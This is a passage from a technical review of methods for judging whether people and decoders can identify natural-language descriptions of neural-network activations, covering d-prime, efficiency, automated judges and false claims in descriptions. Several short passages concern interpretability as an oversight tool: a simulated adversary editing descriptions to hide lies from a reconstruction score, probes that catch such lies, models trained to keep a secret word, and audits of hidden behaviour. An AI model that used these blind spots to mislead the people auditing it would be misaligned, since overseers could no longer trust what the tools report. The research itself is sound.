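The researchers made 5,760 pictures of animals, cars, faces and other objects on unrelated backgrounds. In the harder pictures, the objects also varied in position, size and angle. Each of 104 people saw pictures for a tenth of a second and then chose among eight answers, such as eight categories or eight models of car. The researchers treated each answer as a yes/no question and calculated a d′ from its hit rate and false-alarm rate. This gave 64 values of d′, ranging from about 5 for the easiest tests to about 0.5 or less for the hardest.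 The average was 3.46 for categories, 1.49 for models of car and 0.50 for individual faces.

Two monkeys looked at pictures from the same collection while electrodes recorded from two brain areas, V4 and the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which handles a later stage of vision. For each possible answer, the researchers trained a decoder that computed a weighted sum of the neurons' responses. The choice was the answer whose decoder gave the highest sum. The researchers tested the decoders on pictures not used in training and calculated d′ exactly as they had for people.

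The d′ scores of people and the decoder are comparable only if they are calculated the same way. Suppose someone is right 90% of the time on each of eight answers and spreads the errors evenly. The hit rate is 0.90 and the false-alarm rate is 0.014. Majaj and colleagues' method then gives a d′ of 3.47, while the formula for eight options gives 2.86.

The IT decoder scored high and low on the same tests as people did. With 128 recording sites, its pattern of scores matched the whole group's as closely as one person's typically did, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The V4 decoder did better than people on some of the easy tests and much worse on tests where the objects varied a lot. The researchers estimated that a decoder using about 22,000 V4 sites could equal people's typical score, but adding sites didn't make its pattern of scores more like people's. Because an average d′ can hide such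 differences, researchers who compare readers with decoders should calculate d′ separately for different kinds of text and distractor, and check whether both do worse on the same trials.

The study also shows that a decoder can easily get an unfair advantage over people. Its main analysis averaged each neuron's responses over about 50 presentations of a picture, whereas people saw the picture once. Without averaging, the decoders needed roughly 60 times as many recording sites to perform equally well. The same problem arises with NLAs because the verbalizer can write many different descriptions of one activation. If a decoder combines the vectors rebuilt from ten descriptions, people should see all ten.

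In a fair trial for an NLA, a person could read the nurse's text and four descriptions and choose one. The reconstructor would rebuild a vector from each of the same four descriptions, with the wording unchanged, and its choice would be the description whose vector is closest to the true activation. The texts must be new to the reconstructor, and the researchers should convert both scores to d′ with the four-option formula. They should also calculate each person's d′ separately instead of pooling the answers, as Majaj and colleagues did.

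### Efficiency

Once both scores are in d′, researchers can express the comparison as a single number. Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall introduced a measure called efficiency in the 1950s to compare human listeners with an ideal one. In terms of d′, it is

efficiency = (d′ of people / d′ of the decoder)²

The ratio is squared because d′² is proportional to the number of clues a reader combines, if the clues are independent and equally strong. An efficiency of 25% means that people performed as if they had used a quarter of the clues that the decoder used.

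Suppose people get 76% of two-option trials right and a decoder gets 98%. The two d′ values are √2 × 0.706 = 1.00 and √2 × 2.054 = 2.90, so the efficiency is (1.00/2.90)² = 12%. Measured in percentage points above chance, people do more than half as well as the decoder (26 points against 48). The gap is much larger when measured in evidence because the last few points before 100% require so much more evidence than earlier ones.

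For the same reason, efficiency is very uncertain when the decoder is nearly perfect. If the 98% came from 100 trials, the decoder's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 99.4%. The efficiency would then be between 8% and 23%, even if people's score were known exactly. If the decoder makes no errors, its d′ has no upper limit, so the efficiency could be arbitrarily close to zero.

Tanner and Birdsall's ideal listener did as well as anyone could with the same information. Theorists can calculate that performance for a simple tone in random noise, but nobody can yet do so for descriptions of activations. An efficiency of 12% is therefore relative to one particular decoder, and it would fall if someone built a better decoder, even with the same descriptions and readers. Efficiency can also exceed 100%. For example, it would be 225% if people had a d′ of 1.5 and a weak decoder had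 a d′ of 1.0.

Efficiency can be low even when people read the descriptions well, because the decoder may have relied on claims that can be checked only against the activation. To investigate this, one can train a second decoder to match descriptions with texts without access to the activations. If it also does much better than people, the descriptions contain usable information that people are missing. If it does no better than people, the first decoder's advantage probably came from the activation.

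### What high and low scores mean together

Reporting both d′ values is more useful than reporting only their ratio, because people and decoder can be equally good or equally bad and have the same efficiency. "High" here means well above chance on trials with the same distractors:

| People | Decoder | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The description separates these options in terms that people understand | Harder distractors, and summaries written from the text alone |
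| Low | High | People can't use the information or can't check it against the text | A paraphrase, an independent decoder, or practice with feedback |
| High | Low | The decoder is weak, or the description suits the text better than the activation | A better decoder, and summaries written from the text alone |
| Low | Low | The description leaves out what separates these options, or the trials are faulty | Easier distractors, and a direct test of the activation |

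Both scores may be high only because the description quotes the text. People would recognise the quotation, and the reconstructor could use it to rebuild much of the activation, but nobody would learn anything about the model that the text didn't already show. Both scores can also be high when the description gets the general topic right but many of its details are wrong.

The strongest case for testing people is a result where they score low and the decoder scores high, because the decoder's score alone would have made the descriptions look successful. The remedy depends on the cause. If people improve quickly with feedback, the descriptions follow conventions that people can learn, and a short guide might be enough. If people improve only after another writer rewords the descriptions, the writing is the problem. If neither helps, people may be unable to confirm the distinguishing claims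 from the text.

The opposite result could occur because the description is a fluent summary of the text that reflects little of the activation, or because the decoder ignores details that people notice. The latter is a real possibility for NLAs, since Dingeto found that few specific claims affect the reconstruction. A second decoder, trained to choose between similar descriptions instead of rebuilding activations, would help decide between these explanations.

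The activation may still contain the information when both readers and the decoder score low. Researchers can check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one known property directly from activations. In one of Dingeto's invented scenarios, probes could recover certain details 55% to 72% of the time, but the descriptions stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. In cases like that, better readers or a better decoder wouldn't help much, because the verbalizer left the information out.

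## Models that answer in place of people

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers have built models that predict how people would score. Such a stand-in judge is given the same trials as the readers and should get the same ones right and wrong. If people get 60% of the trials for a unit right, an ideal judge would also score 60%, while an ideal decoder might score 100%. A judge that does better than people would make units look readable when they aren't.

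### The Machine Interpretability Score

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) for units in image networks. The MIS automates the picture trials that people answered in earlier studies.

To measure how alike two photographs look, the judge uses DreamSim, a model that turns each image into a list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity of the lists. DreamSim is built from several existing image networks that were trained further to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

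Of the two new photographs in a trial, call the one that activates the unit more strongly A, and the other one B. The judge compares each of them with the nine strongly and nine weakly activating examples and averages the similarities within each set. These numbers are invented:

| | Similarity to strongly activating examples | Similarity to weakly activating examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
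| A | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The evidence for A is the first difference minus the second:

D = 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40

The judge then converts D into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/t))

The constant t sets how large D must be for p to be close to 1. With t = 0.16, p is 0.92. A unit's MIS is the average of p over 20 trials with different photographs.

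The published formula multiplies D by 0.16, but the researchers presumably divided by it. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so D can't exceed 4, and multiplying would keep p below 0.66. They report averages as high as 0.99 for some groups of units.

The researchers used 5% of the units that people had already scored to choose this constant, so that the judge's scores would cover about the same range as people's. They fitted nothing else to people's scores. If the judge picked the more likely photograph each time, it would be right whenever D was above zero, however slightly, and many units would get perfect scores. Averaging the probabilities instead counts a near-tie as about half a correct answer, which roughly allows for human error.

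Rearranging the formula shows that the judge can also work by elimination:

D = (0.55 − 0.30) + (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.25 + 0.15

The 0.25 comes from the strongly activating examples and the 0.15 from the weakly activating ones. If the strongly activating examples gave no information about the unit, D would still be 0.15 and p would be 0.72. People also use elimination, so including it probably helps the judge predict their scores. But a high MIS, like a high human score, may therefore partly reflect elimination.

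### How closely the score matches people's

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS with human scores from their 2023 study of nine networks, which tested about 30 people on each unit. Across 767 units, the correlation was 0.80. Scores based on 30 answers are noisy, so even a perfect judge couldn't reach a correlation of 1. The researchers simulated 30 people answering correctly at each unit's observed rate, and estimated that the highest possible correlation was about 0.82. The judge's 0.80 is close to that limit, so finding its remaining errors would take more answers per unit.

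For average scores, the correlation was 0.98, but this is less impressive than it looks. The workshop version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), also tried two older similarity models in place of DreamSim:

| Similarity model | Correlation for averages | Correlation for single units |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.5 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
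| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Averaging over many units cancels errors that matter for judging whether people can read a particular unit, so all three would seem equally good on the averages alone. The averages also came from 14 conditions, because two of the nine networks appeared in more than one setting. If the extra settings used less extreme test photographs, on which people did much worse, a judge could get a high correlation largely by scoring lower on the harder trials.

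As a stronger test, the researchers made predictions before collecting any answers. They calculated the MIS for untested units in two of the networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each. The high groups averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low groups averaged 0.63 and 0.59. When 236 people did the trials, their scores were close to these predictions. They did significantly better on the high group than on randomly chosen units, and significantly worse on the low group.

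The correlation in this new test was 0.85. Choosing units from both extremes makes a high correlation easier to get, so the result doesn't show that the judge was more accurate than before. It does show that the judge can find very easy and very hard units in familiar networks. Both networks were among the nine in the earlier data, so the experiment doesn't test the judge on a new kind of network.

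### Scoring 70 million units

With an automated score, researchers can evaluate every unit instead of a sample. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks, taking less than an hour per network on one graphics processor. They estimate that the same study with people would have cost over a billion dollars.

The networks' average scores ranged from 80% to 91%. If people answered correctly that often, their d′ would range from 1.19 to 1.90. GoogLeNet, one of the oldest networks, had the highest average. The best units scored about 95% in almost every network, so most of the variation between networks came from their least readable units. The networks with the most varied units had a distinct group of units that scored only slightly above chance.

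More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50, its average MIS rose to about 0.93 during the first of 100 passes through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that networks first learn simple patterns, such as colours, and later replace them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

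Another explanation is that DreamSim is worse than people at recognising complex patterns. If a unit responds to things people sit on, a person might see what a stool, a bench and a saddle have in common, while a model of visual similarity like DreamSim might not. If accurate networks have more units like this, they would get lower scores even if people could understand their units just as well. Researchers could check this by testing people on units from the most and least accurate of the 835 networks, preferably units with the same MIS.

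The researchers also used the MIS to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs). On one GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.91, SAE directions had no clear advantage. On a less readable layer of ResNet-50, SAE directions raised the average from 0.85 to as much as 0.92, using ten times as many units. In a human study, each of these comparisons would have needed new participants.

### Other judges based on image similarity

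An earlier method omitted the weakly activating examples. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) proposed an Interpretability Index, the average similarity between the five images that most strongly activate a unit. The index doesn't test whether anyone could predict the unit's response to another image.

To validate this approach, the researchers simulated picture trials. Their judge used LPIPS to compare each of the two new photographs with the nine strongly activating examples, and chose the photograph with the closest single match. The researchers then tested how well it predicted people's actual choices, which is stricter than predicting what percentage of people would be right. The AUC was at most 0.71 (chance is 0.5), and the judge's choices matched people's well only in the early layers of a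 ResNet-50, so they limited most of their later analysis to an early layer. LPIPS was also the weakest of the three models at predicting scores for single units.

The percentage of simulated trials answered correctly could have served as the measure of readability, but it was often at or near 100%. The index distinguished between units that tied on this percentage. However, the comparison with people tested only the simulated choices, so it supports the index indirectly.

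*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026), a conference abstract, proposes two tasks for similarity models. In the odd-one-out task, the model tries to pick out the input that doesn't belong with others that strongly activate a unit, much as Paulo and Belrose's readers looked for an intruder among excerpts. The second task compares inputs across units to estimate how many different concepts the units cover. Average readability doesn't measure this, since a thousand units that all respond to dogs could each be easy to understand but tell us little about the network. Neither task requires a written description, so both could work for biological data as well as for images and text. The abstract gives no figures on how closely the models' answers match people's.

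### Language models as judges

For text, the judge is usually a language model. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two models to evaluate SAE units from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. One model read 15 excerpts that activated a unit and wrote a description of it. The judge, GPT-5-mini, used the description to predict which of 15 new excerpts would activate the unit. The unit's score was the percentage of new excerpts that the judge classified correctly.

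Three people repeated the process for 30 units, each giving 450 yes/no answers. On average, their answers matched the judge's 97.3% of the time, but their scores for the units correlated with the judge's at only 0.74, with a range of 0.63 to 0.86.

High agreement can occur with a moderate correlation when nearly all the answers are "no". In this invented example, a person and a judge each answer 450 questions:

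| | Judge says "yes" | Judge says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **Person says "yes"** | 18 | 6 |
| **Person says "no"** | 6 | 420 |

They agree on 438 answers, or 97.3%. But a judge that said "no" every time would agree with the person on 426, or 94.7%, without reading anything. The correlation between the two sets of answers is

r = (18 × 420 − 6 × 6) / (24 × 426) = 0.74

The judge accepted only 18 of the 24 excerpts that the person accepted, which lowers the correlation much more than the overall agreement.

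The invented table happens to give the same two figures as the study, but the study's correlation is between scores for whole units, not individual answers. "Yes" answers were probably also more common in the study than in the table. In one sample prompt, about six of the 15 excerpts fit the description, which concerns round shapes. If a third of all answers were "yes", the same 12 disagreements would give a correlation of 0.94 between individual answers.

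The scores for whole units can have a lower correlation because they are so similar to one another. Each disagreement changes the difference between the person's and the judge's scores by one excerpt out of 15. Suppose that the 12 disagreements affect 12 different units, and that each person and judge pair comes out ahead equally often. If s is the standard deviation of the units' scores, measured in excerpts, then

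r = 1 − 0.2/s²

When s is 0.88, r is 0.74. If the units differed more, so that s was 2, the same 12 disagreements would give an r of 0.95. The average score for each type of SAE in the study was between 0.88 and 0.92, so the units may not have differed much.

The correlation of 0.74 therefore doesn't necessarily mean the judge was poor, and the 97.3% doesn't show that it could identify units people find hard. The correlation is also imprecise because the sample had only 30 units. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.87.

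The people and the judge also used different descriptions. Each person wrote their own after looking at the activating excerpts and before making predictions, while the judge used one written by another language model. The study compares these two complete processes, so it doesn't test whether people would have understood the model's descriptions.

### Before leaving people out

Validation has to compare the judge with people unit by unit, on units that range from easy to impossible. It should also measure how closely people agree with one another, because the judge can't be expected to match each person more closely than that. The *C²R* study doesn't report this agreement. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, the correlation with people depended heavily on which language model served as the judge.

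Correlation alone isn't enough, since it ignores constant errors. If people score between 55% and 75% on a set of two-option trials and the judge always scores 20 points higher, the correlation is perfect, yet for a unit on which people score 60%, the judge's score would imply a d′ of 1.19 instead of 0.36. Researchers who want to use the judge's d′ scores in place of people's should also check that the two are equal.

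Good agreement on one question may not carry over to another. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The same two language-model judges agreed with people at κ = 0.86 on whether an explanation got the task right and 0.75 on the quality of its description, but only 0.48 on whether the plan for testing it was sound. People also agreed less with each other on the test plans.

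Judges also need testing on each new type of description. For synthetic images, the MIS correlated at 0.95 with people's scores, but only for averages. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* adapts a text method to images by having one language model describe a unit from captions of small image patches, and another predict the unit's activity from that description. The resulting scores did not correlate with the usual measures of SAE quality. The usual measures may be poor, but the user study covered only two units, too few to show that the new score predicts what people understand.

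Several studies use statistical tests to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sets aside one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining annotators. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. Avrahamy and colleagues used this test with their three graduate students. Their model judges won against two of the three students on the questions with five options, and against all three when choosing the better of two descriptions. They set the test's allowance for the model's lower cost at 0.15, so a model could win despite agreeing with the other annotators somewhat less often than the student.

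That test requires the same people to annotate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement, which would suit identification studies that give each reader different trials. It repeatedly draws a panel of human answers for each item, replaces one of them with the model's, and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't fall by more than a set amount. About 100 items are often enough. *RouterInterp* (2026) instead finds no significant difference between how often two people agree and how often people agree with a model. This is less convincing, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

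However, researchers designed these tests for labelling, where they want the best label. A model that agreed with the majority more often than any individual did would pass easily. In an identification study, the same model might make fewer mistakes than a typical reader, and its results would then overestimate how well people understand the descriptions.

The judge and the readers may also agree because they use the same shortcut. If both rely on copied words, for example, their scores will correlate highly without showing that either understood the descriptions. Researchers should therefore give the judge the same control trials as people, such as trials with the text hidden or with uninformative example pictures. If people score at chance on a control and the judge doesn't, the judge is using a clue that people miss. If both score above chance, the trial needs fixing.

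Untrained networks provide another control. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that existing measures of SAE quality couldn't reliably distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. When they matched units to concepts that people had labelled, larger SAEs scored higher partly because they had more units to choose from, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE. An untrained ResNet-50 also had an MIS above chance. This score may be accurate, because many of the network's units seemed to respond to colour, which people can also see, but the researchers who measured it didn't test people on that network.

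A judge may also stop predicting people's scores once developers train networks to raise the scores it gives. Zimmermann and colleagues hope that others will use a version of the MIS in training, but warn that this could produce networks that score well and remain hard for people to understand. A network trained this way would need a new test with human readers, even if the judge had passed every earlier one.

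## When people or decoders recognise a description that is false

In the trial about the nurse, readers would still have chosen option C if it had also included the false claim that the model wanted her to be arrested. A description can also be accurate but uninformative if it only summarises the text the reader already has.

### Original and altered descriptions

Denamganaï's perfect score for 40 conversations came from a test in which the distractors described other conversations. His draft paper, from October 2026, also compared each original description with up to eight copies of it that contained false claims. The reconstructor of the same NLA, built for Qwen2.5-7B, again did the matching, and no people took part. The original won a comparison if the vector rebuilt from it was closer in direction to the real activation than the vector rebuilt from the false copy.

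| Distractor | Comparisons won by the original | d′ (converted) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 320 of 320 | about 4.2, after correction |
| Same description with one, two or four claims altered | 56% to 64% | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Same description with one word swapped mechanically | 48% to 51% | about 0 |

The correction adds one comparison and counts it as half right, which gives 320.5/321 and a d′ of about 4.2. But the 320 comparisons aren't independent, because the eight for each conversation share the same original and activation. Counting each conversation once gives 40.5/41 and a d′ of 3.2.

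With one altered claim, the original won 60.2% of comparisons, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.37. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, or from −0.1 to 0.9 in d′, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance. Converting the percentages to d′ assumes that the evidence for the two options varies independently, which is unlikely when they share at least 96% of their wording. Altering more claims didn't clearly make the original easier to identify, but even the versions with four altered claims differed from it by only one or two words. The experiment therefore can't show whether a description full of errors would be easier to reject.

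In one conversation, the original description contained nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The altered version only replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The reconstructor could still find the right activation among all 40 using altered descriptions like this one, succeeding 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

Denamganaï's trials assume that the original description is true, but it may well not be. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check the claims in descriptions from four published NLAs against the source text. For the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, which appears to be the one Denamganaï used, the text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the claims. Some of these claims may be true, since a correct guess about the next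 word counts as unsupported if the text doesn't imply it. But if a claim was already false, altering it replaces one error with another, and the reconstructor should favour the original only about half the time. If that was true of half the altered claims, a score of 60% overall would mean about 70% on the rest.

Nobody knows how well people would do on these trials. Someone who read the conversation might notice immediately that it was about trademarks and get nearly every trial right, but this works only for claims they can check against the text.

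### Why reconstruction overlooks a false claim

NLA training rewards a description for any information that distinguishes its activation from others, such as the topic, language or kind of document. It doesn't directly reward the verbalizer for ruling out a false description of the same activation, because training never compares the verbalizer's description with a false one.

Denamganaï's measurements show that changing one word of a description barely affects how closely the rebuilt vector matches the real activation. The vector rebuilt from an original description missed the real activation by an average of 22 degrees. Changing one word moved the rebuilt vector by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error, and so added only 0.06 degrees to that error. Similarly, a dart that lands 22 cm to the left of its target would be only 0.06 cm farther away if it landed 1.6 cm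 higher. Substituting a description of another conversation added almost 24 degrees.

Light paraphrases, which kept every claim true, added 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor therefore does worse with a true description in new words than with a false one in nearly the same words. Even so, the score of 60% may reflect a weak response to truth, because Denamganaï also tried six ways of swapping a word without deliberately making a claim false, and all six gave results close to 50%. He had predicted that fluent false versions would be harder to reject than clumsy swaps, but they were easier.

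The rebuilt vector may also contain information that a simple comparison of directions misses. A small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output told original descriptions from reworded ones in 90% of comparisons, against 53% for the usual method. But the reworded descriptions were true, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the rewriter's style. Denamganaï hasn't yet tested it on descriptions with altered claims, and he presents his general explanation as a conjecture.

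Experiments by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, which Denamganaï cites, also support the conjecture. They trained one NLA from the usual summaries and another from deliberately implausible ones. After training, the two reconstructed activations almost equally well, with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.70 and 0.68. A language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, down from 21% before the main training, and only 0.7% of the second's.

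Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. They had expected it to fall, because removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose. Their index of unsupported claims and writing defects increased along with the FVE (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). Two quantities that both rise during training will tend to correlate, so the correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes more false claims.

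The same training also made descriptions better at separating similar texts. Lek and colleagues gave a language model the description of either "Alice lent Bob a book" or "Bob lent Alice a book" and asked it questions such as who lent the book. Before the main training, the correct answer was typically two to three times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one. Within a few hundred training steps, it was three to eleven times as probable. Readers' d′ could therefore rise during training while the descriptions became less accurate.

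Verbalizers may get details wrong partly because the activations don't contain them. In his audit of 1,517 claims, Dingeto also trained probes to read the source text's content from the activations. After allowing for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general topic about 18% of the time. If the verbalizer has to state a specific fact that the activation doesn't contain, it can only guess.

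### Descriptions that only repeat the text

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the network beyond its input. Information is privileged if researchers can obtain it from the network's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two systems that answer questions about activations. LatentQA was trained on such questions and receives the activations for a whole text. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a model without further training.

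The questions came from earlier studies of these systems and concerned facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same language model the original text and the question, with no activations. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
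| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither system beat the baseline on average, although Patchscopes produced many answers to each question and got credit if any was right. The tie shows that these questions can't reveal whether a system learns anything from activations that isn't in the text, but it doesn't prove that LatentQA ignored the activations.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations. An ordinary Llama model that answered from this reconstructed text did about as well as LatentQA on most of the six kinds of question. It got 82% of the currencies right, compared with 79% for LatentQA, but did worse on athletes' sports. A decoder could therefore do well by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

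To test whether the answers reflected the model's knowledge or the decoder's own, the researchers invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained a model on their biographies. Decoders that had never encountered these people then answered questions about them from the model's activations. When the invented details matched what a person's name suggested, LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time, and the text-only baseline 36%. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, LatentQA's score fell to 3%. With made-up names and details, neither decoder got any answers right.

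This result could also mean that the activations contained little about the invented people, in which case even a perfectly faithful decoder would have failed. In a follow-up, a probe recovered the details only 18% to 38% of the time, although each question had at most ten possible answers.

Li and colleagues also ran a reverse test, whose result is harder to dismiss. They trained the decoder on facts about the invented people but gave it activations from a model that had not been trained on those facts. LatentQA still answered 12% to 45% of the questions "correctly". Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses from a short list, but the rest must have come from the decoder's own knowledge. The same could happen with an NLA, because its verbalizer is also a language model with its own knowledge.

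These experiments imply that trials with people need a stricter text-only baseline, in which the summaries should come from the same language model as the learned descriptions and match them in style and length. If readers get 90% right with learned descriptions and 88% with summaries, in four-option trials with equally difficult distractors, the d′ values are about 2.45 and 2.31. Nearly all of the apparent success then requires no access to the network.

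The baseline can show that a high score is unimpressive, but a trial built around the text can't easily show that one is impressive. Denamganaï explains that someone who also has information from the activation can outperform a text-only reader only on claims that the text leaves open. His trials could not have revealed such an advantage, because the conversation settled every altered claim.

A better test uses models trained to keep a secret word. Bazzani and Mossing used versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained this way. A language model read the NLA's description of an activation and made three guesses at the word. The test could be adapted for people by showing them the text and the description and asking them to choose the secret from four words. If the text contains no hints, people who don't see the description should score 25%. A higher score couldn't come from the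 verbalizer's own training either, because the verbalizer is made from the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which wasn't trained on the secret.

### Attempts to make descriptions more accurate

As a remedy, Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for claims that matter to the reconstruction. Both raised the score used in training, but he found no improvement when he audited the claims one by one. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what counted as a claim in the training score.

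His more successful method, RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the verbalizer. During the model's training, simple classifiers predict chosen facts from its activations, and the model learns to keep those facts readable while also learning to predict text. In his invented scenarios, newly trained NLAs described the chosen facts correctly almost 100% of the time. The model's prediction error rose by a negligible 0.001 nats.

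The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. With RECAP, 44% of the words that the NLA reported as present in the text were there, compared with 6% without it. Independent probes did better than the NLA's text. Their AUC for ranking true claims above false ones was 0.965 with RECAP (d′ = 2.6) and 0.823 without it (d′ = 1.3).

Dingeto also simulated someone who inserts false words into descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The best edits removed about 87% of the score penalty for lying. A probe on the RECAP model still detected the lies, with a d′ of about 2.4, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. The reconstruction score is therefore a poor way to detect lies written to keep it high, but a probe can work if the model has learned to keep the relevant facts readable.

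RECAP keeps facts readable only if researchers choose them in advance. For other words, the probe did no better than it did without RECAP. Keeping 64 words readable raised the prediction error only slightly, but keeping 512 readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. The effect also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers remain in place. A readable fact may also play no part in the model's decisions. When Dingeto altered the relevant activations, the model's behaviour barely changed.

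Lek and colleagues instead changed the reward for reconstruction. They argue that asking for a single best guess wastes some of the information in a description. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. A description that rules out up and down is informative, but a reconstructor that guesses "right" has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has four equally likely errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for halving the possibilities.

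Their system, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added. The verbalizer earns a reward if the description helps the reconstructor remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between up and right, a description that rules out up makes the answer clear. A DeepSeek language model then scored the descriptions from both kinds of NLA:

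| Model under study | Method | Unsupported claims | Accuracy on facts about the text | Score for predicting the model's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard NLA | 83.7% | 79.7% | 74.9 |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard NLA | 77.8% | 84.2% | 82.4 |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard NLA | 81.3% | 77.5% | 73.6 |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 69.6 |

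The last column measures how well the judge could predict from the description whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims on all three models and kept about the same accuracy on facts about the text, but the judge's predictions from its descriptions were slightly worse on two of the models. Most of its claims were still unsupported. The reward still depends on predicting the activation, so a false claim that helps predict it can increase the reward, as Lek and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't test whether Flow-NLA descriptions do better against versions with altered claims.

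### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld argue that better reconstruction could never close the gap between identifying an activation and explaining it. They imagine a description that combines two claims, that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activations, deleting the second might not affect the score. Replacing the second with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

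The same argument applies to people in an identification trial. If the text contains an apology, a reader can choose this description because of the word "sorry", whether or not the description is right.

Intervention is a more direct test of an explanation. Šekrst and Geld describe a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers thought it first represented Texas and then used this to reach Austin. When they replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas pattern had played no part in the answer, replacing it should not have had this effect.

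Defenders of NLAs can reply that interventions have confirmed some NLA explanations too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rhyme that the model wrote by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description. They also edited a description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model's choices changed accordingly. When a model ignored a tool's result, NLA descriptions indicated that it was reusing an earlier answer, and a separate analysis of its internal computation supported this. An automated auditor with an NLA also found the cause of a model's hidden behaviour without access to the model's training data, which auditors using earlier tools had needed.

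These results show that NLA descriptions can contain true information about what a state does. They also count against the strongest version of Šekrst and Geld's argument, that the explanatory part of a description makes no difference to the reconstruction. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" must have moved the rebuilt vector, because the researchers used the difference to steer the model.

Šekrst and Geld answer that the edited word only directs the reconstructor to another region of activations. Steering then shows that the state affects the model's choice, but not that it is a belief about rewards, as the description might suggest. It could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. They also point out that independent confirmation is hardest to get where people most want to use NLAs. For example, when researchers make a prompt look more artificial,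 descriptions suggest more often that the model suspects a test, but a state that only registered artificial formatting would respond in the same way.

Their objection is a convincing reason to limit what we conclude from the reconstruction score. It doesn't make every explanation in an NLA description equally suspect, because an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of an intervention has passed a test that a wrong one would often fail. But the published successes are selected cases, so they don't show how often such explanations are right.

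Auditing tasks with known answers could supply that rate, but results so far are mixed. Bazzani and Mossing marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions and a wrong option in a final one, then gave them all to Qwen3-8B. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A language model then had to judge from an NLA description whether the mark had misled Qwen3-8B. Performance on this task stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and the changes that improved most other scores didn't help. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite another study in which NLAs were no more useful than the transcript for predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

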